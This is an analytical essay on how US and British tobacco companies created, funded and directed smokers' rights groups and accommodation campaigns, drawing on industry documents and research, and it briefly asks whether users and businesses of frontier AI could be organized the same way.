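# Tobacco industry smokers' rights groups and the accommodation campaign, and whether AI users and businesses could be organized in the same way

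## Smoking restrictions, the tobacco companies and the sources of evidence

Smokers' rights groups claim to speak for smokers against restrictions and taxes. In the United States they multiplied from the mid-1980s, when the two largest cigarette makers, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, began to pay for them. The companies also recruited restaurant, hotel and retail associations and promoted "accommodation", an alternative to bans in which smokers and non-smokers would share premises using separate sections, ventilation and courtesy. Lawsuits later forced the companies to open their files, so outsiders know these campaigns in unusual detail. Makers of other products that governments want to restrict could in principle use the same methods, including the developers of the most capable AI systems, who have very large numbers of users and business customers.

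### From separate sections to smoke-free laws

The US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. American health bodies first responded by spending just under a decade informing and persuading individuals, according to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*, with lessons for schoolchildren and simple media messages for adults. Many highly educated smokers quit, but consumption per adult fell only modestly, and public health workers regarded the effort as a failure.

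A smoker could answer such campaigns by saying that the risk was his own to take. Second-hand smoke weakened that answer. A waiter who breathes it all evening has not chosen to smoke, so the case for restricting smoking no longer rests on protecting adults from themselves. The National Cancer Institute's *The Impact of Smoke-Free Policies* (2020) defines second-hand smoke as the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette and the smoke that the smoker breathes out. Company papers call it environmental tobacco smoke, or ETS. The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that it causes disease in healthy non-smokers, and in January 1993 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed it as a human carcinogen. An industry analysis of 1987, *Social-Political Context of Cigarettes*, had already found "convincing evidence" that the public saw more risk in second-hand smoke than before.

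The first state laws restricted smoking in particular places or divided rooms into smoking and nonsmoking areas. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973. Minnesota's Clean Indoor Air Act of 1975 applied much more broadly but let owners set aside smoking areas. By 1984 the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, counted restrictions in 37 states and Washington, D.C. Its paper is excerpted in the State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents*.

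Separate sections were a much better answer to complaints about annoyance than to concerns about disease, because smoke drifts. *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation*, a survey of California hotel managers, cites earlier tests by the same researchers that found more nicotine in the air and on the surfaces of non-smoking rooms in hotels that also had smoking rooms than in hotels that had none. Campaigners therefore pressed for smoke-free laws, which ban smoking throughout a class of indoor places. Cities and counties acted first. Fichtenberg and Glantz reported in *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (2002) that, by August 2001, 234 American communities required all workplaces to be completely smoke-free, and 185 of them included restaurants. Many employers had banned smoking without a law requiring it, so 69% of Americans who worked indoors outside the home already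 had a smoke-free workplace in 1998–9. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies* counts 74 countries with comprehensive smoke-free policies by 2022.

Local councils wrote the strictest rules, so the companies sought state preemption laws, which bar local governments from passing stricter rules than the state's. Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris vice president, explained the plan to the company's vendors in a January 1994 speech quoted in SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Magazine 890300*. Under the plan, state laws would establish smoking areas that no local government could remove, and the accommodation programme would be a "tactical weapon" in getting those laws passed.

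### What the companies expected to lose

Merlo also gave the vendors the commercial reason: people who cannot smoke at work, in shops or in restaurants smoke less, and many quit.

The companies had been estimating this for a decade. One Tobacco Institute presentation in the State of Oklahoma collection used a 1984 poll in which people who worked under smoking restrictions, most of which were light, smoked about one and a quarter fewer cigarettes a day than people who did not. Across about 15 million Americans, that came to nearly 7 billion cigarettes a year, or 350 million packs. The presenter valued the loss at $233 million "at a dollar a pack", which is consistent only if the manufacturers kept about two-thirds of each dollar.

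Philip Morris estimated the effect of workplace smoking restrictions more carefully in 1992. Smokers whose workplaces banned smoking altogether consumed 11 to 15% less than the average smoker and quit at a rate 84% higher. If every workplace went smoke-free, the company's staff expected average consumption to fall by 8.7 to 10.1% from its 1991 level and the quitting rate to rise by 74%. Milder rules, such as designated smoking areas, had "very little effect on consumption". In their memo, staff therefore recommended that the company keep supporting accommodation. According to a 1993 industry estimate, a drop of three to five cigarettes a day per smoker would cost manufacturers more than a billion dollars a year.

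These figures may be too high, because a corporate affairs department that wants a budget for fighting bans gains from a large number. Fichtenberg and Glantz offer a comparison from the other side, since Glantz is a long-standing opponent of the industry. They pooled 26 studies from the United States, Australia, Canada and Germany. In totally smoke-free workplaces, employees who continued to smoke had 3.1 fewer cigarettes a day (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 3.8), and the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower. They calculated that if the remaining American workplaces also became smoke-free, consumption per head would drop by 4.5% and the industry would lose $1.7 billion a year in sales. The 4.5% is about half of Philip Morris's percentage, but it counts only the workplaces still without a ban, and there were far fewer of those than in 1991.

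The studies compared workers before and after a ban, or workers under different rules, so part of the difference may come from who works where. Still, the two parties agree closely on the size of the effect, despite their opposite interests. They agree less well on partial rules. In the three pooled studies that allowed a comparison, a policy that let people smoke in some areas had about half the effect of a total ban, which is more than "very little". By either estimate, a separate section cost the companies much less than a ban, which explains why they would spend money to defend separate sections.

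### Creating a group, paying one, and finding one that agrees

Cigarette companies knew that their obvious interest in restaurant smoking made their arguments for it less believable, so they needed other people to make the case. Tina Walls, the Philip Morris vice president for state government affairs, said in 1994 that the industry's economic warnings about bans "had no credibility with the public".

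A front group is an organization that appears independent but was created or is controlled by a sponsor whose role is hidden or played down. A third-party ally is an existing organization, with its own members, that takes the sponsor's side, whether or not it is paid. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means presenting a campaign that a sponsor organized as a spontaneous movement of citizens. Writers on tobacco often use "front group" more loosely. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any organization "created and/or funded" by tobacco companies, usually with the tie concealed or minimized. Under that definition, a restaurant association with decades of history and one cheque from Philip Morris could be classed with a group that a public relations firm invented. They should be treated separately, because the restaurant association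 had members and opinions before it received the cheque.

The National Smokers Alliance is an example of a group that its sponsor created. Philip Morris funded it and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller organized it, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry front groups*. The best-documented case of paying existing groups is the hospitality trade. Dearlove, Bialous and Glantz found in *Tobacco industry manipulation of the hospitality industry* that the tobacco industry, led by Philip Morris, gave money to existing associations and set up its own where it found none willing.

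Agreement without payment is harder to document because there are no payment records. One likely case is in an undated memo to Philip Morris, written after October 1992, in which Tom Humber set out Burson-Marsteller's advice on fighting the EPA's findings. He claimed credit for broadening a resolution of the U.S. Conference of Mayors so that it criticized the EPA. Humber mentions no payment to the mayors, who had their own grievance about federal rules that cities had to pay for. They agreed with the company about the EPA, but not necessarily about cigarettes.

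Whether a company paid for a group, whether the members meant what they said, and whether the group changed a law are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A paid group can have sincere members but no influence, and a group can decide a vote without being paid.

### Olson's argument and four questions

The Los Angeles Times article *Philip Morris’ Ad Campaign Touts Smokers* reported in June 1988 on advertisements in which Philip Morris presented the country's 55.8 million smokers as an economic force. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large size is a handicap for a group, which may explain why smokers needed a sponsor.

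His reasoning starts from the fact that a lobby's victory benefits the whole group. If a smoking ban fails, every smoker gains, including those who did nothing. Suppose the victory is worth V to the group, the campaign costs C, and one member receives a fraction F of the benefit. That member will pay for the campaign alone only if F × V is greater than C. Somebody is likely to meet this condition if a few members hold large shares, but nobody does if millions hold tiny ones, and each is then better off leaving the work to the rest.

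A rough calculation shows why the companies had more reason to organize than individual smokers did. Five companies made almost all American cigarettes in the mid-1990s. If they shared the $1.7 billion in lost sales equally, each would lose $340 million a year, so a $20 million campaign would be worth paying for even if it had only a modest chance of success. If a ban inconvenienced each of the 55.8 million smokers by the equivalent of $50 a year, together they would lose about $2.8 billion, more than the companies. But no smoker would spend $20 million to save $50, and a $20 donation would not noticeably change the odds. Olson thought that large groups organize mainly when they can offer selective incentives, benefits that go only to those who join. A sponsor can also solve the problem by paying for the organizing. Smokers may therefore have been unhappy with restrictions even though they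 had no movement until the companies paid for one, and this funding does not prove that the companies controlled the members.

Non-smokers are a counterexample to Olson's argument, because they won despite being a larger and more diffuse group than smokers, with small individual stakes. The early record fits the argument fairly well. The Tobacco Institute claimed in 1984 that the industry had faced more than 1,000 public smoking bills in a decade and defeated over 90% of them. The 234 local ordinances of 2001 fit less well. Non-smokers may have succeeded partly because health organizations, and later programmes financed by tobacco taxes, bore organizing costs for them, much as the companies did for smokers. Olson's argument is better read as a description of the obstacles large groups face than as a prediction that they always lose.

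Four questions follow for any group that claims to speak for users of a product, or for businesses that depend on it.

1. What would its members lose? A firm whose sales might fall has a different stake from a customer who faces an inconvenience.
2. Do they see themselves as a group? People can share a habit without wanting to share a cause, and advertisements about the economic power of smokers were partly an attempt to supply the missing identity.
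3. Will they act? Writing to a legislator takes time, and a sponsor can lower the cost. Humber proposed a letter to the smokers on Philip Morris's mailing lists, with a free telephone number to call if an employer announced a ban.
4. Do legislators believe them? *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of how Philip Morris fought rules on disclosing cigarette ingredients, describes trade associations and businesses used to create the appearance of local and broad-based opposition. That appearance is worth something only while legislators accept it.

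A group that passes all four tests is a constituency in the full sense, meaning that its members, whether people or firms, share a stake in a policy and legislators expect them to act on it.

### How the companies' papers became public, and what they can prove

Researchers published the first study based on the tobacco industry's internal documents in 1995, as Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri recount in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). The study used leaked papers to show that the industry had known for decades that its products caused cancer and addiction. In May 1998, Minnesota's settlement with the companies opened a depository of trial documents to the public. In November, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which required the companies to put their litigation documents on websites and pay $206 billion over 25 years (the figure given in *Public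 versus internal conceptions of addiction*). The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps the papers in a searchable archive.

A federal court then tested many of the companies' internal papers at trial. It ruled in 2006 that Altria (the renamed parent of Philip Morris), R.J. Reynolds and other companies had violated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organized crime. The ruling ran to 1,682 pages and identified 145 acts of racketeering, according to Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*; after eleven years of appeals, the companies began to publish court-ordered corrections in November 2017. The trial matters as evidence because the companies' lawyers could dispute what the papers meant, whereas no one challenges a reader's interpretation in an archive. But the case was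 about fraud on the public, so the judge did not have to decide whether any smokers' group had changed a vote.

The papers are much better evidence of intentions and payments than of effects. Executives wrote to one another about what they wanted, and accountants recorded what it cost. Humber's memo shows why the evidence of effects is weaker. It is a contractor's pitch for more work, full of things that Philip Morris should do, including a lawsuit that he admits the company had already rejected more than once. When he does report a result, he counts activity. He says that a drive for signatures on a petition to President Bush brought in about 350 letters, but not whether they made any difference. The Tobacco Institute's boast of defeating 90% of bills is also weak evidence, because most bills in state legislatures die whatever lobbyists do, and the Institute was justifying itself to the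 companies that paid for it.

Most published studies of the archive come from tobacco-control researchers, who choose the search terms and the quotations. Glantz is an author of both the workplace review and the hospitality study, which ends by warning health advocates that, with rare exceptions, talking to organized restaurant associations means talking to the tobacco industry. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* says that community organizations that took industry money were "deployed" against regulation, a word that implies the money bought obedience. This doesn't make the quoted memos less genuine, but it does mean that a finding of payment deserves more trust than a finding of control, and that a claim about what happened in a legislature needs evidence from outside the companies' files, such as votes, surveys, sales figures or legislators'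 recollections.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A restriction on it would be a binding limit on training, releasing or using those models, such as a pause, a licence or a capability threshold. The developers would have the most concentrated stake in opposing a restriction. Businesses that build on the models and people who use them every day might join the opposition, but all four questions drawn from Olson are open for these two groups.

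## Company records: how R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris organized American smokers

R.J. Reynolds began organizing smokers into small local groups, town by town, in 1986. Philip Morris began paying for a single national membership organization in 1993. The Reynolds records are franker because its field staff wrote regular reports telling managers what had worked and what hadn't. More of the detail about the Philip Morris group comes from journalists who disliked it.

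### Finding smokers who already agreed

In November 1986 Tom Ogburn, Reynolds's director of public issues, wrote to the chief executive, Edward Horrigan, that "anti-smoking extremists" were gaining control of the legislative process. Hardly anyone opposed them in public, which Ogburn thought made it look as if smokers did not care about their rights. He proposed the Partisan Project to correct that impression. According to SourceWatch's *Partisan Project*, the company searched a database of millions of smokers for people who agreed with it on at least one major issue, then gave them arguments, media training and "avenues for opposition".

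Reynolds therefore had little need to change anyone's mind. It had millions of names to choose from, so it could look for smokers who were already annoyed. Recruits chosen this way probably meant what they told their legislators, but they were a poor sample of smokers in general.

Smokers who sent in rebate coupons gave Reynolds their names and addresses, and the company used these lists to invite them to meetings, according to *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen*, a 1989 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor. Smith and Malone (2006) point out in *‘We will speak as the smoker’* that tobacco companies usually keep their commercial and political messages apart, but here Reynolds used its customer lists for both marketing and political organizing. This spared it the most expensive step in organizing a large and scattered group, finding the members.

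Reynolds set out its ambition most fully in a 37-page plan titled *Building a "Public Constituency"*. It wanted "the largest, most vocal constituency of individuals in America", with a smokers' rights group in each of the 750 metropolitan areas of more than 25,000 people. By the end of the year it expected to have 550 groups in 500 of those areas, and another 50 in smaller places. The planners admitted to gaps in city centres and among minorities. SourceWatch's *Building a "Public Constituency"* gives the archive's date for the plan, 1987, but that is probably too early, because the planners described groups that already varied "in age, size and quality", and Reynolds was still organizing a round of 239 first meetings in 1989.

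### The first meeting and what followed it

One of those 239 meetings took place in Springfield, Illinois. Reynolds compiled a list of local smokers, posted the invitations, rented a hotel room and supplied the speakers, along with soda, cookies, lighters and ashtrays. It did not advertise the meeting, to keep local health groups away. The audience watched a scripted programme and a videotape that portrayed smokers as a persecuted minority. Speakers talked about the taxes smokers paid and their economic influence, and urged them to fight restrictions, but never mentioned the health effects of smoking. At the end, the organizers formed a local smokers' rights group by asking people to sign up for a monthly meeting.

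The writer in The Christian Science Monitor opposed such groups and considered them "little more than an economic tool of the tobacco industry", but conceded that some members no doubt believed in the cause and that a few groups had stirred up resistance to local health measures. The people at the meeting knew that Reynolds had sponsored it, so if anyone was misled, it was the officials who later heard from them.

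Reynolds then gave each group a free newsletter with "action alerts" about smoking bills in the reader's state, a political action guide that explained how to organize against a local ordinance, and a toll-free hotline for smokers. The Tobacco Institute added a kit of talking points, draft letters and preprinted postcards to officials. Philip Morris contributed a manual for smokers and a service that sent editorials to local newspapers.

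By the end of January 1991, more than 28,000 requests for a Tobacco Institute brochure on youth smoking had come in through *Choice*, the Reynolds newsletter, compared with 2,500 from the Institute's own media advertising. Ordering a free brochure takes much less effort than attending a council meeting, but the comparison shows the value of a list of people who had already responded once.

Field coordinators kept the groups running. They recruited members, held meetings and handed out agendas, petitions, letters to editors and a telephone script for calling elected officials, according to *‘To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts’* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013), a study of tobacco companies' links to the Tea Party movement. In 1993 two former coordinators started a firm called Ramhurst with Reynolds's support, and by 1994 it was coordinating the groups under contract.

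### South Carolina in 1991

*1991 South Carolina Plan* (Hughes, 1991) shows how one coordinator organized smokers in a single state. Janet Hughes already had six groups, all meeting monthly, and wanted four more, in Beaufort, Rock Hill, Sumter and Myrtle Beach. Beaufort was too small to meet the company's threshold of 25,000 people unless she counted the surrounding area. But its state senator, Jim Waddell, chaired the Senate Finance Committee, which any cigarette tax would have to pass through. Waddell smoked, and Hughes considered him "tobacco friendly". He had narrowly won his last two elections and had since become more responsive to constituents, so she thought a local group would "help maintain his resolve". She put off Myrtle Beach until later in the year, partly because tourism made its population transient.

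The main threat was a tax increase. South Carolina charged 7 cents a pack against a national average of 24, the state was short of money, and one bill proposed 50 cents. Hughes was content with the state's smoking restrictions. She called its new Clean Indoor Air Act, which allowed smoking in designated areas and set a maximum fine of $25, "the best proactive legislation in the nation". The company's lobbyists expected the attorney general to rule that the act overrode stricter local ordinances. The state's lung, heart and cancer associations had shared one lobbyist the previous year.

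Hughes handled hotline callers in steps, each of which screened out people who were merely curious. A caller who lived near an existing group received a packet of information, and the group's leader received a copy of the letter. Other callers learned that their area had no group and that they could write or call back if they wanted to start one. Hughes then telephoned anyone who did, to judge the person's "interest, ability and energy". If she was satisfied, she sent a start-up package and called again two or three weeks later.

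She also planned to have four committed leaders, whom she called disciples, travel the state and help other smokers form groups. Her reason was that recruits would be impressed by the commitment of "another smoker (not RJR paid)". The disciples were unpaid and apparently sincere, but Reynolds would cover their mileage, meals and lodging through her expense account.

Hughes also wanted members to report local businesses that were considering smoking restrictions and to volunteer for the committees that wrote smoking rules at their workplaces. Workplace bans cost the companies far more in sales than designated smoking areas did, so a member on such a committee could help the industry a good deal even if legislators never heard of the group.

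### What the coordinators complained about

Reynolds held a training day in Columbia, the state capital, on 26 January 1991. Thirty-nine people from seven groups came and thanked the company for holding it. Hughes described three of her six existing groups as strong, one as new and one as mediocre. The sixth, in the tobacco-growing area around Florence, had been strong until its members fell out with Reynolds staff at a tobacco festival.

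Things were worse in the Southwest. SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Partisan Movement Weekly Activity Report* quotes a coordinator's November 1990 report. One leader was frustrated that his members only wanted to "gripe". Another had resigned as president, tired of people who "just wanted to sit around and get drunk". A third group drew about 20 people to each meeting, none of whom would do anything. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the coordinator could count on five people.

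The same report lists some successes, including $100 that one group raised at a Smokers Rights Ball. More usefully, two groups persuaded local hospitals, one of them a veterans' hospital, to reopen smoking rooms on their ground floors, and were pressing for rooms on every floor. A hospital administrator may give in to a few determined visitors, particularly when no organized opponents are present.

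These complaints are good evidence, since a coordinator had every reason to make the groups look active. They come from one region in one week, so they cannot establish that most groups were like this. But they fit a programme that set targets for the number of groups. A coordinator could found a group by holding one well-catered meeting, and the target did not measure whether people kept attending.

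### Fifteen calls to each council member

In February 1991 the city council of Arlington, Texas, considered an ordinance that would have restricted smoking in workplaces and public places and required separate ventilation systems in restaurants. Ogburn (1991), in *Public Issues Weekly Update February 4*, told his superior Tom Griscom how the company had responded. Over the weekend before the vote, his department telephoned smokers to generate 15 calls to each of the nine council members, or 135 calls in total. The department put three undecided members first, then three who opposed the ordinance, and left the three supporters until last.

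On Tuesday, 5 February, the council rejected the measures by 7 votes to 2. If Ogburn's count was right, there were only six opponents and undecided members combined, so at least one presumed supporter must have changed sides. Council members mentioned the smokers' calls in their discussion. This is better evidence of influence than the petition counts that public relations firms usually reported, because it describes something the councillors did. Still, Ogburn was reporting on his own department's work, and the calls were not the only possible cause. Separate ventilation is expensive, so restaurant owners could have objected to it without Reynolds's help.

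Ogburn wrote that his staff had called "smokers", but he did not mention a smokers' rights group in Arlington. The company needed a telephone list and a weekend for this kind of work, and it could have done the same in a city where nobody had ever attended a smokers' rights meeting.

The rest of the report shows staff adjusting the technique to each target:

- In New Jersey, where the governor had vetoed a bill against discrimination towards smokers, group leaders sought meetings with the heads of both legislative chambers while a phone bank prepared to call about 12,000 activists. It would skip the districts of the 11 legislators who had voted against the bill.
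- Pennsylvania's governor had proposed raising the cigarette tax by 30 cents a pack. Reynolds planned to ask half the smokers it reached to call their legislators and the other half to write.
- In Montana, callers were to remind legislators that voters had rejected a similar tax by 59% to 41% three months earlier.
- Minnesota's governor was expected to propose an increase of 20 to 25 cents, and Reynolds arranged a "direct connect" phone bank to his office.

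Reynolds also had a Volunteer Action Center that operated 24 hours a week and had 136 people signed up. It helped with the Iowa and Montana campaigns. For a referendum in Greensboro, North Carolina, where the company had many employees and allies, Reynolds contacted its workers and tobacco-trade supporters as well as the smokers' groups. Ogburn noted that the New Jersey effort was "closely coordinated" with the company's state lobbyists. The company decided which official smokers would call and when, although smokers chose whether to make the call.

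### What the newsletters told their readers

The companies' publications prepared smokers for such requests. In *Tobacco industry smokers' rights publications*, Cardador, Hazan and Glantz (1995) randomly selected 58 issues published between 1987 and 1992, sorted the sentences into themes, and counted the mentions of each theme by year and publication. The number of publications rose quickly over the period, and the counts were highest from 1990 to 1992, when Reynolds was also building its local groups.

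Political and social action was the largest category on average across the years. The publications also tried to refute the evidence that second-hand smoke is harmful, which their readers would encounter at a council hearing. Other material appealed to patriotism. Fallin and colleagues found that a 1989 *Philip Morris Magazine* article on excise taxes and a 1993 mailing from Massachusetts smokers' groups both invoked the Boston Tea Party.

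It is less certain whether readers did what the newsletters urged. The Southwest coordinator's report suggests that many enjoyed feeling aggrieved but took no action.

### The National Smokers Alliance

By 1993 the cigarette companies were losing support in Washington. In July, Philip Morris staff wrote in a draft plan that even representatives from tobacco states were "losing heart for defending smokers' rights". The manufacturers' joint lobby, the Tobacco Institute, was also shrinking. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Industry Strikes Back to Curb Anti-Smoking Onslaught* (1994) reported that the Institute's budget had fallen from $40 million to $15 million in a year and its staff from 80 to 40, while Philip Morris and Reynolds ran separate advertising campaigns.

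The July draft was a plan for what became the National Smokers Alliance, or NSA. Philip Morris conceived the group, planned it with Burson-Marsteller and provided almost all its money, according to Fallin and colleagues. Its president, Tom Humber, had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller and earlier been director of government affairs at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. Its vice president, Gary Auxier, had worked on the same account. Philip Morris's files include the NSA's budget assumptions for 1994 and its operating plan for the second half of that year.

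Rampton and Stauber recount in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"* that Burson-Marsteller spent millions of dollars of tobacco money to start the National Smokers Alliance. Stauber (1994) describes the recruiting in *National Smokers Alliance*. The firm bought full-page newspaper advertisements with toll-free numbers, hired telemarketers, and sent paid recruiters, mostly unemployed college students, into bars and bowling alleys in Chicago, Atlanta, Seattle and other cities. Anyone who called received three free months of the newsletter, ten cards for recruiting friends, and stickers for shops and restaurants. The stickers read "I am a smoker and have spent $_____ in your establishment." A member who signed up ten others at $10 each could win a T-shirt.

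The manager of the membership drive claimed that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 members in two months. That is about 220 each, or nearly four a day, which is plausible for someone paid to recruit in bars. A typical Chicago member had probably spent only a few minutes talking about the cause. The NSA claimed more than 300,000 members by mid-1994 and over 3 million when it closed in 2001. If 3 million people had each paid $10, the NSA would have collected $30 million, yet Humber blamed the closure on the effort that raising money would require. Most of the 3 million had probably never paid, or had paid once and stopped.

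In 1994 the National Smokers Alliance (NSA) used the list to write to hundreds of thousands of smokers, asking them to send letters to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had proposed restricting smoking at work. In 1996 it submitted thousands of comments from members to the Food and Drug Administration opposing proposed tobacco rules. Humber testified against a smoking ban in Maryland. The NSA also ran advertisements, including *The Lifestyle Police* in the *Boston Globe* in 1995, and joined local fights over smoking ordinances.

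### A sponsor that reporters soon found

The NSA left its corporate backers' names off its materials. Four years earlier, a Tobacco Institute spokeswoman had said the industry should stay away from smokers' groups because people would see them as "an arm of the tobacco industry" if it paid them and brought them to Washington.

The concealment did not last. In May 1994 the *National Journal* reported that the NSA was "increasingly looking like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller". When Philip Morris set up a group to dispute the science on second-hand smoke, its executives gave the work to a different firm, APCO, because of the publicity about Burson-Marsteller's role in the NSA. The company also seems to have been ready to admit some involvement. In a 1994 draft statement it acknowledged working with four other tobacco-related companies to "facilitate the development" of the NSA, which understated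 its role, since it had invented the group and paid nearly all its bills.

Philip Morris also worried that the NSA's members might quit smoking. The NSA's stated mission was to "empower" smokers, but polls found that 70% of adult smokers wished they could stop. Rampton and Stauber quote a strategy paper in which industry staff called empowerment "somewhat dangerous" because they did not want to empower smokers "to the point that they'll quit". Unions and farmers' lobbies do not usually have to fear that their members want to leave the occupation. The NSA had to keep smokers angry about restrictions without encouraging them to reconsider smoking itself.

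In 1999 the National Smokers Alliance (NSA) filed an ethics complaint about Senator John McCain. Philip Morris condemned it as a personal attack and withdrew its support, and in July Humber wrote to Lorillard, another cigarette maker, asking for money. The NSA continued for another year and a half, although these events led some accounts to date its end to 1999. On 25 January 2001 it announced that its board had voted to dissolve it (National Smokers Alliance, 2001). Humber insisted that it was neither "out of money" nor "defeated" and said that such disputes were now settled in the courts rather than through politics. The announcement named Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard as contributors, along with small businesses and members.

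Philip Morris created the NSA and could cripple it by stopping its funding, but the quarrel over McCain suggests that the company did not approve everything Humber did.

### Wins and losses

In *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), the political scientist Michael Givel examined the results of the National Smokers Alliance (NSA). He saw the group as an application of "consent engineering", Edward Bernays's theory that public relations specialists can shape public opinion to support a client's policy. The NSA combined this with ordinary lobbying. Health groups relied on lobbying and public education, and had no equivalent national organization created by a public relations firm. Givel concluded that the NSA's attempts to weaken tobacco rules and taxes were effective "only for some campaigns".

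In a conference abstract, Givel reported the results of the NSA's campaigns from 1994 to 1999. The NSA won four national campaigns and lost one, won one state campaign and lost three, and won 19 local campaigns and lost 12. He compared this record with a well-known remark by Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist in Maryland, who had said that health advocates could not compete with him at the state level and that he could not compete with them locally. The NSA did the opposite, losing most of its state campaigns and winning most of its local ones, although four state campaigns are too few to conclude much from.

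It is also hard to reconcile with Fallin and colleagues' description of the smokers' rights groups as "ineffectual", particularly at stopping local smoke-free laws. Scale explains part of the discrepancy. Thirty-one local campaigns in six years is about five a year, while Stauber wrote in 1994 of hundreds of local bans in California alone since 1988. The NSA could have won most of the campaigns it joined and still barely slowed the spread of local laws. It may also have chosen campaigns it expected to win.

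A win also doesn't mean that the NSA caused the result. Reynolds had hired another public relations firm to run a coalition of 39 organizations that campaigned against the same OSHA proposal, and Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group that also took tobacco money, campaigned against it too. To isolate the NSA's effect, a researcher would need comparable towns where it stayed out. The tally supports only the smaller claim that the NSA's opponents often beat it.

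### What each design could give a lobbyist

Someone lobbying a city council would have got more from the Reynolds network. Councillors care about voters in their own city, and Reynolds could supply a few local people who had met each other, learned the arguments and could speak at a hearing. In a place like Beaufort, even a small group might matter to a senator who had nearly lost his seat. But the groups needed constant attention, and one that its coordinator neglected might turn into a drinking club. Hughes planned to telephone every group leader before and after every monthly meeting.

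The NSA was better suited to federal agencies and the press. An agency that invites public comments has to deal with thousands of letters, and the president of an alliance with 300,000 members can testify or appear on television in a way that the leader of the Flagstaff group could not. A national list also costs less per name to maintain. But the NSA's members had no ties to one another, so if a legislator had asked to meet some of them, Burson-Marsteller would have had to find them.

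Reynolds had both smokers' rights groups and a phone bank, and by the late 1990s Philip Morris was using its own lists to get people to attend hearings. *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts* describes how in 1997 the company telephoned smokers in Winthrop, Massachusetts, to find people who were "articulate" and "strongly opposed" to a proposal to end tobacco sales in the town. Between 200 and 400 people attended the hearing, and most of them opposed the proposal. Philip Morris and Reynolds also encouraged restaurant owners, retailers and smokers to attend a similar hearing in North Adams, and more than 50 "partisans and coalition partners" came.

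Those turnouts are much better than the ones the Southwest coordinator reported. The threat was greater, since a sales ban affects every smoker and every shop that sells cigarettes. The companies also asked people to turn out on one particular evening over an issue in their own town, whereas Reynolds had been asking smokers to come back every month.

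## Membership figures and surveys: how many smokers joined and what smokers wanted

If the National Smokers Alliance really had more than 3 million members, about one American smoker in twenty belonged to it. In an industry survey in Italy, 1.7% of smokers said they would join a smokers' group, and 72.2% wanted more state regulation of smoking in public. Smith and Malone report the survey in their study of about 1,100 internal documents on smokers' rights groups that tobacco companies created or planned in at least 26 countries.

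These answers deserve more trust than most polling on smoking, because they came from the industry's own survey and were of no use to it. Some smokers may still have exaggerated their support for regulation to seem considerate. Although 1.7% is a small share, it would mean 17,000 members for every million smokers. But people who say they would join a group often don't, and hardly anyone in Britain joined.

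### Forest's search for members

The British group Forest (Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco) dates from 1979. Forest says its founder, Air Chief Marshal Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, set it up after someone told him to put out his pipe at Reading station. Tobacco Tactics' *History of Forest*, which critics of the industry wrote from internal industry documents, adds that he wrote to British American Tobacco (BAT) in 1978 looking for a paid position running a consumers' association for smokers. BAT staff told him that the industry had been considering something similar. Both accounts could be true, since the incident at the station may have led him to look for a sponsor.

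The manufacturers paid Forest's start-up costs, and Foxley-Norris hoped that subscriptions would eventually replace their money, but they never did. An advertising campaign cost £70 for each member it brought in, equivalent to about £260 in 2011. A drive to sign up tobacco industry workers also failed. Forest asked 10,000 retailers to join, and four did.

The retailers' figure is the most surprising. Shopkeepers earned money from cigarettes, and they could join without thinking of themselves as smokers, let alone persecuted ones. Some may have felt that their trade associations already represented them. Others could leave the work to somebody else, which would fit Olson's argument.

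By about 1981 Forest was inactive, and the companies considered dropping it. But they worried that anti-smoking campaigners would present its collapse as proof that the public had turned against smoking. They agreed to give Forest more money if it restructured and replaced its chief executive.

### A spokesman without a membership

The new Forest did not depend on recruiting members. The Tobacco Advisory Council, the manufacturers' trade body, recommended a public relations firm, Good Relations, and planned to guide the firm's work on Forest through almost daily contact. Good Relations was to write the job description for Forest's first director, Stephen Eyres, and later prepared briefings for him, including answers on the critical issues.

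The companies wanted a group that could speak more harshly than they could. A 1983 document linked Forest's success to its becoming "an aggressive and intemperate adversary", on the theory that editors and politicians would pay more attention to an extreme group. The manufacturers could then appear neutral. Eyres wrote in his 1985 report that Forest's strength was that it could comment quickly, without the product liability worries that inhibited a cigarette company.

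A real membership could have interfered with this. If Forest's members had shared the Italian sample's opinions and voted on Forest's policy, they might have told it to support more regulation.

Forest did well with journalists despite its size. In *Great wheeze, Marjorie*, Marks (1997) found three full-time employees, one of them a non-smoker, in a shabby London office. Reporters covering a new health study needed someone to disagree with it, and Forest was available to comment. It also planned to send a smoker to the constituency surgery of each of Britain's 659 members of parliament, which would require volunteers as well as a press office.

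Elsewhere in Europe, tobacco companies jointly supported several smokers' groups under the name Smokepeace. Denmark's smokers' group called itself Hen-Ry, a contraction of the Danish for "considerate smokers". In the Nordic countries, smokers' groups gained a more formal role through consultative status, which meant governments asked for their opinion on proposed rules. Officials who consult widely want to hear from every affected group, and smokers had few other representatives. *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* observes that organizations represented users of other drugs, while smokers had no structured lobby except the pro-tobacco one.

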